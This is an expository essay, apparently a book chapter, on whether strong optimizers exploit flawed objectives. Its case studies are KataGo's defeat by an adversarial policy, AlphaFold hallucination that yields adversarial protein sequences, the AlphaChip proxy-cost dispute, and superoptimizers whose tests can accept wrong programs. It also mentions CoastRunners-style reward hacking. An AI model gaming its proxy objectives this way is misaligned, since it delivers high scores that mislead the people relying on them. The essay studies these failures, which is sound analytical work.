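One could argue that the objective was wrong after all, because people wanted a program that could beat anyone and KataGo trained only to beat itself. Let u(A, B) be A's average result against B when each plays both colors equally often, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. People want u(KataGo, B) to be high even when B is the opponent that does best against KataGo. In self-play, the average result is u(KataGo, KataGo), which is always zero because one copy's win is the other's loss, so it cannot reveal a weakness to other players.

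But training also keeps searching for moves that beat the current copy. If it continued until no possible player could do better than break even against that copy, KataGo would have no weakness left to exploit. Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably reach this point, but real training stops far short of it, in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A perfect version of KataGo would not lose to the cyclic attack, whereas a perfect optimizer of the CoastRunners reward would still go in circles. This is a good reason to attribute KataGo's losses to incomplete search rather than to its objective. The losses are also not goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a different goal in new situations, because KataGo's mistakes serve no other goal.

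KataGo's defeats are therefore good evidence that excellent average results can hide serious failures, though only weak evidence that strong optimization finds perverse solutions. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve outside Go, where the rules are less clear and an attacker has more options. That seems reasonable, although their attackers had the advantage of unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed.

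The adversary is also an optimizer, and it did what its designers wanted. But suppose a team had wanted a strong Go player and had scored each candidate by how often it beat KataGo, which would seem a sensible proxy because KataGo plays so well. The cyclic adversary would have scored 97 percent, even though an amateur can beat it.

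## AlphaFold: from predicting structures to designing proteins

KataGo failed when an opponent searched for positions that its network misjudged. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a similar problem. It is very accurate on most natural proteins, but when designers first searched for new proteins that it would score highly, almost none of them worked in the laboratory.

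A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions that had known amino acid sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, after decades of experiments, the known structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids.

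### What AlphaFold 2 learned to predict

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms as input. The related sequences give clues about the protein's shape, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution are probably in contact in the folded protein. It can also use known structures of similar proteins. It returns coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens.

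The first part of the network compares the sequences and builds a table of how each pair of amino acids relates. The second part starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates them into position. The network runs several times, with the output of each run added to the input of the next.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental results. The main part of the loss is the frame-aligned point error. For each amino acid k, the training procedure lays the predicted structure over the measured one so that k has the same position and orientation in both. It then measures d(k, i), the distance between the predicted and measured positions of each atom i. The error is the average, over all k and i, of

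min(d(k, i), c)

where c is a fixed cap. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the prediction gets both halves right but bends the hinge the wrong way. Whichever half k belongs to, the atoms in that half fit and the atoms in the other half don't, so about half of the distances are large. The cap stops those distances from drowning out the rest. A mirror image of the protein also scores badly, even though all the distances between its atoms are correct.

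The network also learns to predict its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted local distances match the real ones. Jumper and colleagues compared this score with the true accuracy for 10,795 protein chains published after the training data. The correlation was 0.76, and the best-fitting line was close to true accuracy = pLDDT.

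Nearly all of AlphaFold's optimization happened in training, which took about 11 days and 10 million samples. The finished program calculates a structure directly, in about a minute for a medium-sized protein, rather than searching through possible shapes for one with a high score. Its only selection is at the end, when it picks the most confident of five trained networks. The training procedure was therefore the only strong optimizer that could have exploited a flaw in the objective. There was little to exploit, because the loss measures distance from the experimentally determined structure, and a network can hardly reduce that distance across thousands of different proteins without predicting their shapes.

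The objective had gaps, and DeepMind repaired some of them. While assembling a structure, the network often broke the chemical bonds that hold the chain together. The designers added a penalty for this late in training. They also added a final step that adjusts the atoms with a physical model. Jumper and colleagues found that this step does not improve the usual accuracy scores. It only removes impossible bonds, which barely affect those scores.

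### The blind test

The main evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest that has run every two years since 1994. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters are still working out, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Entrants can't tune their programs to the answers because the structures aren't public yet. Accuracy improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and programs still couldn't accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

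At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the contest's ranking and the runner-up scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The error figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein because some of those mismatches come from flaws in the experiment, though Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that others will be real mistakes. AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in its training data. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

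AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Other groups soon released open programs of similar accuracy, including Chai-1 and Boltz-1. In May 2026 the program ESMFold2 produced an open atlas that greatly increased the number of predicted structures, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

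At CASP17 in Rome in November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and then chooses among their predictions.

Predicting a structure and choosing the best prediction are separate skills. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on structure prediction. They did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models mostly remember structures.

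### Where the accuracy runs out

According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold produces the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. That structure is a proxy for how the protein behaves in a living cell. The two agree for most proteins that hold a single stable shape, but many proteins, or parts of them, don't hold one.

Disordered regions are stretches of a protein with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long, loose ribbons, which at least look unstructured. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by diffusion, starting from randomly placed atoms and removing the noise step by step. This gives sharp local detail even where the prediction is uncertain, so the model sometimes produces compact, plausible structure in regions that have none. Experiments often cannot locate the atoms in these regions, and PDB entries then leave them out. The training loss then has nothing to compare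 the false structure with, which probably explains why ordinary training didn't remove it.

The developers made two changes, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. They added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so that the new network would learn to draw disordered regions as loose loops. They also changed the program's ranking of candidate structures to favor those with more surface exposed to water. The extra training data greatly reduced the problem, and the invented regions that remain usually get very low confidence scores.

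A similar fix worked less well for chirality, or handedness, which distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image and can determine whether a drug works. In one benchmark, the developers divided a candidate prediction's ranking score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein, but 4.4 percent of the chosen predictions still had handedness errors.

AlphaFold 3 also has difficulty with proteins that take several shapes. Cereblon, which helps cells dispose of other proteins, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drugs. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, and that rerunning it from different random starting points doesn't produce the protein's natural range of shapes.

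AlphaFold 3 also responds weakly to mutations. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With 40 percent of the chain replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for the average single-chain protein. With 20 percent replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual cutoff of 0.6 for a confident prediction.

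Some of the unchanged predictions could be right, since natural relatives often share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ. Nobody had measured the shapes of the mutants, so Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold's own prediction for the original protein. The results are harder to excuse for 15 proteins known to switch folds, where the predictions barely changed even when the researchers mutated the regions that trigger the switch.

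Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran the most direct test for drug design in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They took CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced every amino acid in its binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of what had held the ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs all still placed it in the same spot. When the researchers filled the binding site with bulky phenylalanine instead, some of the programs still put the ATP there, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

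They then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes in three ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. With each alteration, more than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed the same. High confidence did little to rule out this error. Among complexes with confidence scores above 80, between 42 and 52 percent still had a correct-looking pose after the alterations, compared with 78 percent when the site was intact.

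The researchers inferred from chemistry that the molecules should leave, without testing the mutants in a laboratory. The programs also have to place the molecule somewhere, because they can't output that it doesn't bind. They did respond when the team made a sugar molecule fit its pocket less and less well. Chai-1 moved it out at once, and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually. Still, the programs rarely moved the molecule, which suggests that they often recognize a familiar protein without working out the forces in its binding site. Like KataGo's trouble with rings, this looks like a gap in the training data, since the PDB contains few ruined binding sites.

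### Running the predictor backwards

Unlike a biologist who wants the structure of a known sequence, a protein designer has to find a sequence for a new protein. One approach, called hallucination, is to start with a random sequence and keep changing it until AlphaFold confidently predicts a well-formed structure.

Let f be the network, θ its internal numbers, s a sequence and x the measured structure. Training and design then solve different problems:

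- Training: change θ to reduce the error between f(s; θ) and x.
- Design: keep θ fixed and change s to raise the confidence of f(s; θ).

*Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* describes the same switch in terms of gradients, which show how a small change in some quantity would affect the score. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's internal numbers, while design can use them to adjust the input sequence. The design problem no longer includes x, so no experimental measurement constrains the search. The written objective is now AlphaFold's confidence, which had been a useful estimate of how accurate its predictions were.

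Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* to design rings made of identical protein chains. They specified only the length of a chain and the number of copies. At each step, the program changed the sequence, gave AlphaFold 2 the required number of copies, and scored the predicted structure by two measures of confidence and one of symmetry. It used a Monte Carlo search, which favors changes that improve the score but sometimes accepts changes that lower it to avoid getting stuck. Successful runs usually settled on a ring within a few hundred steps.

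The team picked 150 designs with high confidence scores and put their genes into bacteria. Almost none of the proteins dissolved properly, a basic requirement for working with them. The median yield was 9 milligrams per liter of culture. A few were slightly soluble, but none of those passed both checks on whether the chains had assembled and folded as designed.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which get high confidence from the network but have unrealistic physical properties. This is plausible because even rare errors can outnumber the sequences that work. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Suppose one in a billion would fold and score highly, while one in a million would score equally high but not fold. The network would be wrong about only a millionth of all sequences, yet a search that stops at the first high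 score would find a sequence that doesn't fold about 1,000 times as often as one that does.

AlphaFold's training gave it little reason to distinguish sequences that fold from sequences that don't. Evolution had already removed most sequences that don't fold, and the PDB mainly records structures that experimenters managed to solve. Feldman and colleagues' finding that AlphaFold is insensitive to mutations supports this explanation, though they tested a later version, mostly on natural proteins. If a network predicts the same fold after many disruptive changes, a search can make those changes without lowering the score much.

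This is specification gaming, but unlike the CoastRunners boat, the designs scored highly because of the evaluator's errors. A search of only a few hundred steps was enough to find designs that an otherwise reliable predictor scored too highly.

Selecting by AlphaFold's confidence can also improve accuracy. To predict how antibodies attach to their targets, Abramson and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 up to 1,000 times per complex and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. Accuracy was still improving at 1,000 runs. The sequences were real and every candidate was a prediction of the true structure, so the search had far less room to find something absurd.

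### A second model and a trip to the laboratory

The failed rings turned out to have good shapes but bad amino acid sequences. Wicky and colleagues kept the predicted backbones and used another network, ProteinMPNN, to design new sequences for them.

ProteinMPNN solves the reverse of AlphaFold's problem. It takes a protein backbone and predicts the likely amino acid at each position, one at a time, from the surrounding geometry and the amino acids it has already chosen. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues trained it on natural and designed proteins from the PDB (*Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, 2022). Given the backbones of natural proteins, it recovered 52.4 percent of the original amino acids, compared with 32.9 percent for Rosetta, an older program based on physical energy calculations.

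That recovery rate is itself a proxy. Dauparas and colleagues point out that a single wrong amino acid can stop a protein from folding while barely changing the rate. They also found that adding random noise to the training backbones lowered recovery on real structures but produced sequences that AlphaFold more often predicted would fold into the intended shape. They judged the noisier training better for design, so they accepted a lower recovery rate to get closer to what they wanted.

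For each ring, Wicky and colleagues generated 24 to 48 new sequences and used AlphaFold to check that they would still form it. A few dozen checks leave much less room for lucky errors than hundreds of steps of search. The results in bacteria were very different from the first round:

| | Sequences from the AlphaFold search | Sequences from ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
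| Produced in soluble form | Virtually none | 71 |
| Median soluble yield | 9 mg per liter | 247 mg per liter |

Of the 96 new designs, 50 had about the right size, and a stricter measurement confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The team obtained crystal structures for seven designs, which differed from the predictions by a median of only 0.6 ångströms. The comparison between the two batches is not perfectly controlled, because the second had to pass slightly stricter filters, but the filters could hardly explain such a large difference.

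ProteinMPNN probably helped because it proposes sequences typical of proteins with a given backbone, rather than maximizing AlphaFold's confidence. It therefore has no particular tendency to produce sequences that AlphaFold gets wrong. A separate predictor, RoseTTAFold2, could not confidently predict the structures of most of the original sequences, but it succeeded with almost all of ProteinMPNN's. Running it before ordering any genes might have exposed many of the failures. A second predictor is less useful as a check if the search also optimizes for its confidence.

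AlphaFold can also filter designs made by another program. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) tested this on binders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. A binder can fail because it doesn't fold as planned, or because it folds correctly but doesn't attach to the target. The team used Rosetta to generate about 2 million designs for each target. They then tested about 15,000 that passed the usual physical filters and about 5,000 that AlphaFold also predicted would bind. On the two targets where both sets contained working binders, AlphaFold's set had success rates 8 and 30 times higher. It also contained binders for two targets where the other set had none. But success rates stayed below 1 percent, and neither method found a binder at one other site.

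BindCraft, a later program, returns to direct search and includes the repairs. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its three steps. First, BindCraft follows gradients through a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on protein complexes, looking for a sequence predicted to bind the target. Next, a version of ProteinMPNN rewrites the amino acids outside the contact area to make the protein more soluble. Finally, BindCraft filters the designs using physical measures and the predictions of a second AlphaFold network that was not trained on complexes.

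According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report that between 10 and 100 percent of the designs they tested bound to their target, depending on the target. The targets differ from those in Bennett and colleagues' work, so not all of the improvement over 1 percent comes from the method. BindCraft keeps the amino acids that the search chose for the contact area, and many of its designs work, unlike the failed rings. Optimizing against AlphaFold can therefore produce working proteins if other models constrain the rest of the design.

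The second AlphaFold network is only a partial check, because it has much the same architecture as the first and was trained on overlapping data. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* mentions a related worry, that methods like BindCraft may outperform others partly because they use the same predictor to optimize designs and to filter them. Researchers still count a design as a success only after it passes laboratory tests, which do not share the predictor's errors.

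### What this has meant for drug discovery

AlphaFold's predictions help experimenters interpret their data, for example when fitting atoms into blurry electron microscope images. A more relevant test for drug design is whether a program can predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position without being told where the binding site was, according to Masters and colleagues. The best earlier method placed 38 percent that accurately. Predicting how antibodies bind to their targets is harder. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a 47.9 percent success rate for AlphaFold 3 on a benchmark of antibodies and their targets, with only 13.4 percent of the predictions reaching high quality.

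Designed binders can be useful starting points for drugs, but they don't work for every target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports a test in which outside users ran BindCraft without adjusting it. They got short protein fragments that bound strongly to the cancer-related protein MDM2 and to a site on another protein, WDR5. They detected no binding for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that several existing cancer drugs act on.

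A molecule that binds is still far from being a medicine. It must also reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do more good than harm, and AlphaFold's objective includes none of these requirements. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to design drugs with AI, reported that its new system's predictions were more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3's on a hard benchmark of proteins and small molecules. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding that November, it reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, but its first drug programs were still on their way to clinical trials.

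## Learned chip placement

AlphaChip is a Google system that arranges components on computer chips. Measuring a layout's quality can take days, whereas a program can score a finished chess game exactly and at once, so Google trained AlphaChip on a quick estimate of quality. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of chips, but outside researchers dispute whether the system works better than older methods.

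### What chip designers want

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. A block can contain millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger components such as memories. A list called the netlist specifies which components must be wired together. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Other software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires.

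Designers want a layout that is fast, uses little power and takes up little area. Speed depends mostly on timing, because each signal has to arrive before the clock tick when it is needed. Engineers measure lateness as negative slack. The worst negative slack is the lateness of the slowest path, and the total negative slack is the sum for all late paths. The layout must also be possible to manufacture, with enough room for every wire and no violations of the factory's spacing rules.

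These aims conflict, so human designers work by trial and error. They propose a placement, wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate it, then revise it, and can repeat this for months (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*).

### How AlphaChip places macros

The paper, which appeared in the journal *Nature*, describes a method with five steps:

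1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
2. A neural network, the policy, takes the netlist and the partly finished layout as input and gives each grid cell a probability. The program rules out cells that would become too full and picks one of the rest at random, using those probabilities. It places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest.
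3. When all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
4. The program calculates a score for the whole layout, called the proxy cost. The policy's reward is the negative of this cost, and it earns nothing for the steps before.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make low-cost layouts more likely, and the process starts again.

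Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), then for up to six more hours on each new block. The first stage, called pre-training, later became central to the dispute.

### The proxy cost

Mirhoseini and colleagues describe the output of commercial design software as their "true reward". But the policy needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, so they used a score that a computer can calculate in milliseconds:

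cost = W + λC + γD

W estimates the length of the wires. For each connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its endpoints and adds the rectangle's width to its height. It then averages these sums over the connections and divides by the width plus height of the whole block. C measures congestion, or how much of the wiring space the layout uses in the most crowded grid cells. D measures how full the fullest cells are. The *Nature* paper sets both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01, but Google engineers later recommended 0.5 for each, according to *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023).

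The formula has no term for timing. Signals generally take less time to cross shorter wires, so W is a reasonable stand-in, but an average can hide one slow path. Suppose a block has ten connections and its width and height add up to 50 units. Two layouts both have C = 0.9 and D = 0.8. In layout A, nine connections are 2 units long and one is 12, for an average of 3. In layout B, all ten are 3.5 units long. With both weights at 0.5, the costs are:

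- A: 3/50 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.91
- B: 3.5/50 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.92

A has the lower proxy cost. Suppose that a signal takes 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) plus 20 for each unit of wire, and that the clock requires it to arrive within 250. Every signal in B takes 170 picoseconds, so B meets the timing limit. The signal on A's long wire takes 340, so A misses the limit by 90 picoseconds.

### Whether it beats the alternatives

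The *Nature* paper compared the method with human engineers on five TPU blocks. The method's layouts had better worst-case timing than the engineers' on all five blocks, but better total negative slack on only two. They used less power on three blocks and had shorter wires on three. RePlAce, an academic placement program, produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks.

Mirhoseini and colleagues also tested simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes, similar to the search that produced the failed protein rings. Despite having more computing time, annealing produced layouts with 14.4 percent more estimated wire length and 24.1 percent more congestion than the learned method's. Both figures are parts of the proxy cost, not measurements of the finished layout.

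A second group at Google, working with outside researchers, disputed the annealing result in a 2022 manuscript, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, which reported that annealing won when set up properly. Google declined to publish the manuscript after an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support its claims. Google also fired a researcher who had alleged fraud in the original work, and the researcher sued. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write in *That Chip Has Sailed* that a Google investigator stated in a court filing that the researcher had admitted having no evidence of fraud.

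*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) is the broadest critique of the *Nature* paper. Markov works at Synopsys, which sells competing design software, and Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov was a coauthor of the Google manuscript. Markov argues that timing results are noisy and that five blocks are too few to show an improvement in something the method did not optimize. Markov also objects that the advertised six hours left out pre-training. These are reasonable criticisms of the evidence, but they do not show that the method fails.

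Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran the main outside tests. Kahng helped develop RePlAce and reviewed the *Nature* paper. In 2023 the group tested Google's published code on public chip designs and found that annealing and commercial software did better.

Goldie and colleagues, then at Google, replied that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never been trained on a game of Go. They also objected that the group had used 26 programs to collect training data instead of 512, used 8 graphics chips instead of 16, stopped training too early, and tested older chip technologies. Google's results suggest that pre-training matters, since on one public design a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the quality a pre-trained one reached in six.

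*Nature* began investigating the paper in September 2023 and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". On the day of the addendum, Google released a pre-trained version of the policy and named the method AlphaChip, announcing both in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

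The San Diego group then repeated its tests with the released policy. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, reports results for three public designs, each in three chip technologies, including a 7-nanometer one. The group used 256 data-collecting programs and trained for up to twice as long as Google's instructions suggest. It kept to eight graphics chips, citing an earlier Google paper that recommended that setup.

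Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and produced shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had better total negative slack in more than half of the cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases on the two larger designs, and commercial software produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one large design it used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics chip as ten processors, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial software.

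The group probably ran AlphaChip correctly, because their run got a proxy cost of 0.761 on Google's public test design, lower than the 0.787 Google had reported. Annealing got a lower cost still, 0.750.

Google's best evidence comes from its own chips. In May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by final quality without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. Google then used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar project to support a research paper. That is persuasive evidence that the layouts are good enough to use, but outsiders cannot check whether another method would have done better, because the blocks are secret and the commercial programs' licenses forbid public comparisons.

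At the start of 2026, the public evidence favored annealing, commercial software and human experts over AlphaChip. The San Diego group knew of no published, independent reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025, whereas other researchers had replicated its own annealing results. AlphaChip may still be better on TPUs, since it was pre-trained on earlier TPU blocks. Google recommends that other users pre-train on their own blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. The San Diego group tried this and got worse results than with Google's pre-trained policy, but it used flipped and shifted copies of a single design, which are much less varied than 20 different blocks.

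### Whether it produced perverse layouts

Critics complain that AlphaChip's layouts are mediocre and take a lot of compute to produce. They do not describe any layouts that score well but would make absurd chips. A method can perform worse than simulated annealing without producing such layouts.

If the cost were only W, the best layout would stack every component in one spot, where the wires would have almost no length. The density limit rules this out, and the other two terms discourage milder crowding. Engineers had dealt with this problem long before AlphaChip, so Google started with a written objective that already included the fix.

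Google's engineers made further corrections by looking at finished layouts. They tried several congestion weights on one TPU block and found that 0.1 gave a good balance, with better timing and less congestion. The policy could not flip macros to shorten the wires, so they added a separate step to do that.

Even with these repairs, the proxy cost is a poor guide to which of two good layouts is better. Cheng and colleagues compared the proxy costs of 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, an open-source processor, with the results after full routing. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack, a measure of timing. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore had better total timing in only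 about 55 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar result from the 2023 tests by noting that the correlations were mostly positive and that useful proxies are often weak, as with next-word prediction in language model training. They also objected that the test left out layouts with a high proxy cost. That objection is fair, because a score can separate bad layouts from decent ones without being able to rank the decent ones. But a strong optimizer soon reaches the decent layouts and then relies on the proxy cost to choose among them.

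The updated tests include a striking example. These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older 45-nanometer technology:

| Method | Proxy cost | Worst lateness (picoseconds) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 144 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.057 | 205 | 1,203 |
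| RePlAce | 1.151 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 97 | 322 |

Annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst total timing, and the human expert had the reverse. The two layouts had the same estimated wire length, so the whole difference in cost came from density and congestion. Yet the software routed all six layouts without breaking any spacing rules, which suggests that the proxy cost penalized the human layout for crowding that did little harm.

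Goldie and colleagues had warned that the weights might need adjusting for older technologies, where crowding causes fewer problems. In the 7-nanometer version of the same design, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, but its total lateness was 425 nanoseconds, much closer to the human expert's 357. Pre-trained AlphaChip's total lateness was 1,449 nanoseconds. A lower proxy cost does not reliably improve or worsen timing.

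The damage was also modest. The 45-nanometer design had a target of 1,300 picoseconds per clock tick, or about 769 megahertz. If its slowest signal is 230 picoseconds late, the chip can still work with a tick of 1,530 picoseconds, or about 654 megahertz. The human layout would allow about 716 megahertz. The written objective did not fully capture the intended outcome, but the result is a somewhat slower processor, whereas the CoastRunners boat never finished its race.

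### How later stages catch a bad layout

Before manufacture, a layout goes through several stages that measure what the proxy cost only estimates. At Google, commercial software first fixes the macros in place, positions the standard cells and estimates timing, power and congestion. Mirhoseini and colleagues state that a layout won't meet its timing requirements later if its worst signal is much more than 150 picoseconds late at this point, or if congestion exceeds 1 percent. Three of RePlAce's layouts were unusable because they exceeded these limits.

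For the TPU in the *Nature* paper, Google then sent the design to another company, which routed the wires in detail, built the network that distributes the clock signal, and made further improvements. Typically, software also checks the routed layout against the factory's spacing rules. If a layout fails, engineers can move the macros, run the placement program again with different weights, or ask the circuit's designers to change the logic.

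Human engineers also decide which layouts to use. Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts on the measurements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*, when Google announced the AlphaChip name in 2024, Google and the chip company MediaTek used the system for only some blocks, and people still did most of the design work.

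Like the laboratory tests of designed proteins, these checks work well partly because the optimizer does not train on their results. AlphaChip also only moves components, without changing the circuit's logic, whereas Google's later program AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to circuits themselves. If AlphaChip produced an absurd layout, engineers would most likely lose some computing time and have to place the block again.

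## Compilers, superoptimizers and AlphaDev

AlphaChip's engineers had to finish a layout before they could tell whether a low proxy cost meant a good design. Compiler engineers are better placed because they can often prove that an optimized program gives the same results as the original. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. It may apply any change that makes the program faster or smaller, as long as the program's defined behavior stays the same.

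Ordinary compilers do little searching because they mostly apply rewriting rules that engineers wrote by hand. Superoptimizers search through thousands or even trillions of candidate programs, so they are a better test of whether strong search finds perverse solutions. The programs they find rarely give wrong answers, but can lack properties that people want and that aren't part of the program's defined behavior.

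### From quick tests to proofs

The idea dates from 1987, when Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that looked for the shortest way to compute a given function. It tried every combination of instructions, first of length one, then of length two and so on, until it found one that matched the original. One example was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A standard compiler used nine instructions, and Massalin reckoned that clever programmers could manage with six. The search found four:

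1. Double x. This moves its sign bit into the carry flag, a single bit that records overflow.
2. Subtract a second register and the carry flag from that same register. It now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled x. This sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry flag.

The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number, and 0 + 0 = 0 for zero. The method is very odd but not perverse, because it gives the right answer for every number.

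Massalin's first version compared two programs as logical formulas to prove that they were equivalent. It could check only 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of about three instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on chosen inputs, which raised the speed to 50,000 a second. For signum, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. A program that failed only on numbers outside that range would have passed, so Massalin also inspected the results by hand, and had found no incorrect ones. Inspection by hand is practical for a dozen instructions but not for much longer programs.

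STOKE, a superoptimizer from Stanford University, makes random changes to a program instead of trying every possibility. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, give each candidate a cost with two terms:

cost = eq + perf

The correctness term, eq, measures how far the candidate's results differ from the original's, and is zero only if the two programs are equivalent. The speed term, perf, estimates the running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction. Like the search behind the failed protein rings, STOKE sometimes accepts a change that raises the cost. The probability of accepting a rise of Δ is e^(−0.1Δ), which is 37 percent for a rise of 10 and less than 1 percent for a rise of 50.

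A theorem prover can determine whether two programs are equivalent, but it ran well under 100 checks a second, far too few for this kind of search. STOKE therefore runs most candidates on test inputs, normally 32, and counts the wrong bits in their outputs. It can run almost 500,000 of these tests a second.

This cost can favor a wrong program. Suppose the original takes 9 units of time and outputs 1100 and 0011 on two tests. A candidate takes 5 units and outputs 1101 and 0011. It has one wrong bit, so its cost is 5 + 1 = 6, compared with 9 for the original. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) puts a weight on each term, so designers can make errors count for more. But no weight can penalize a program that passes all the tests and fails on some other input.

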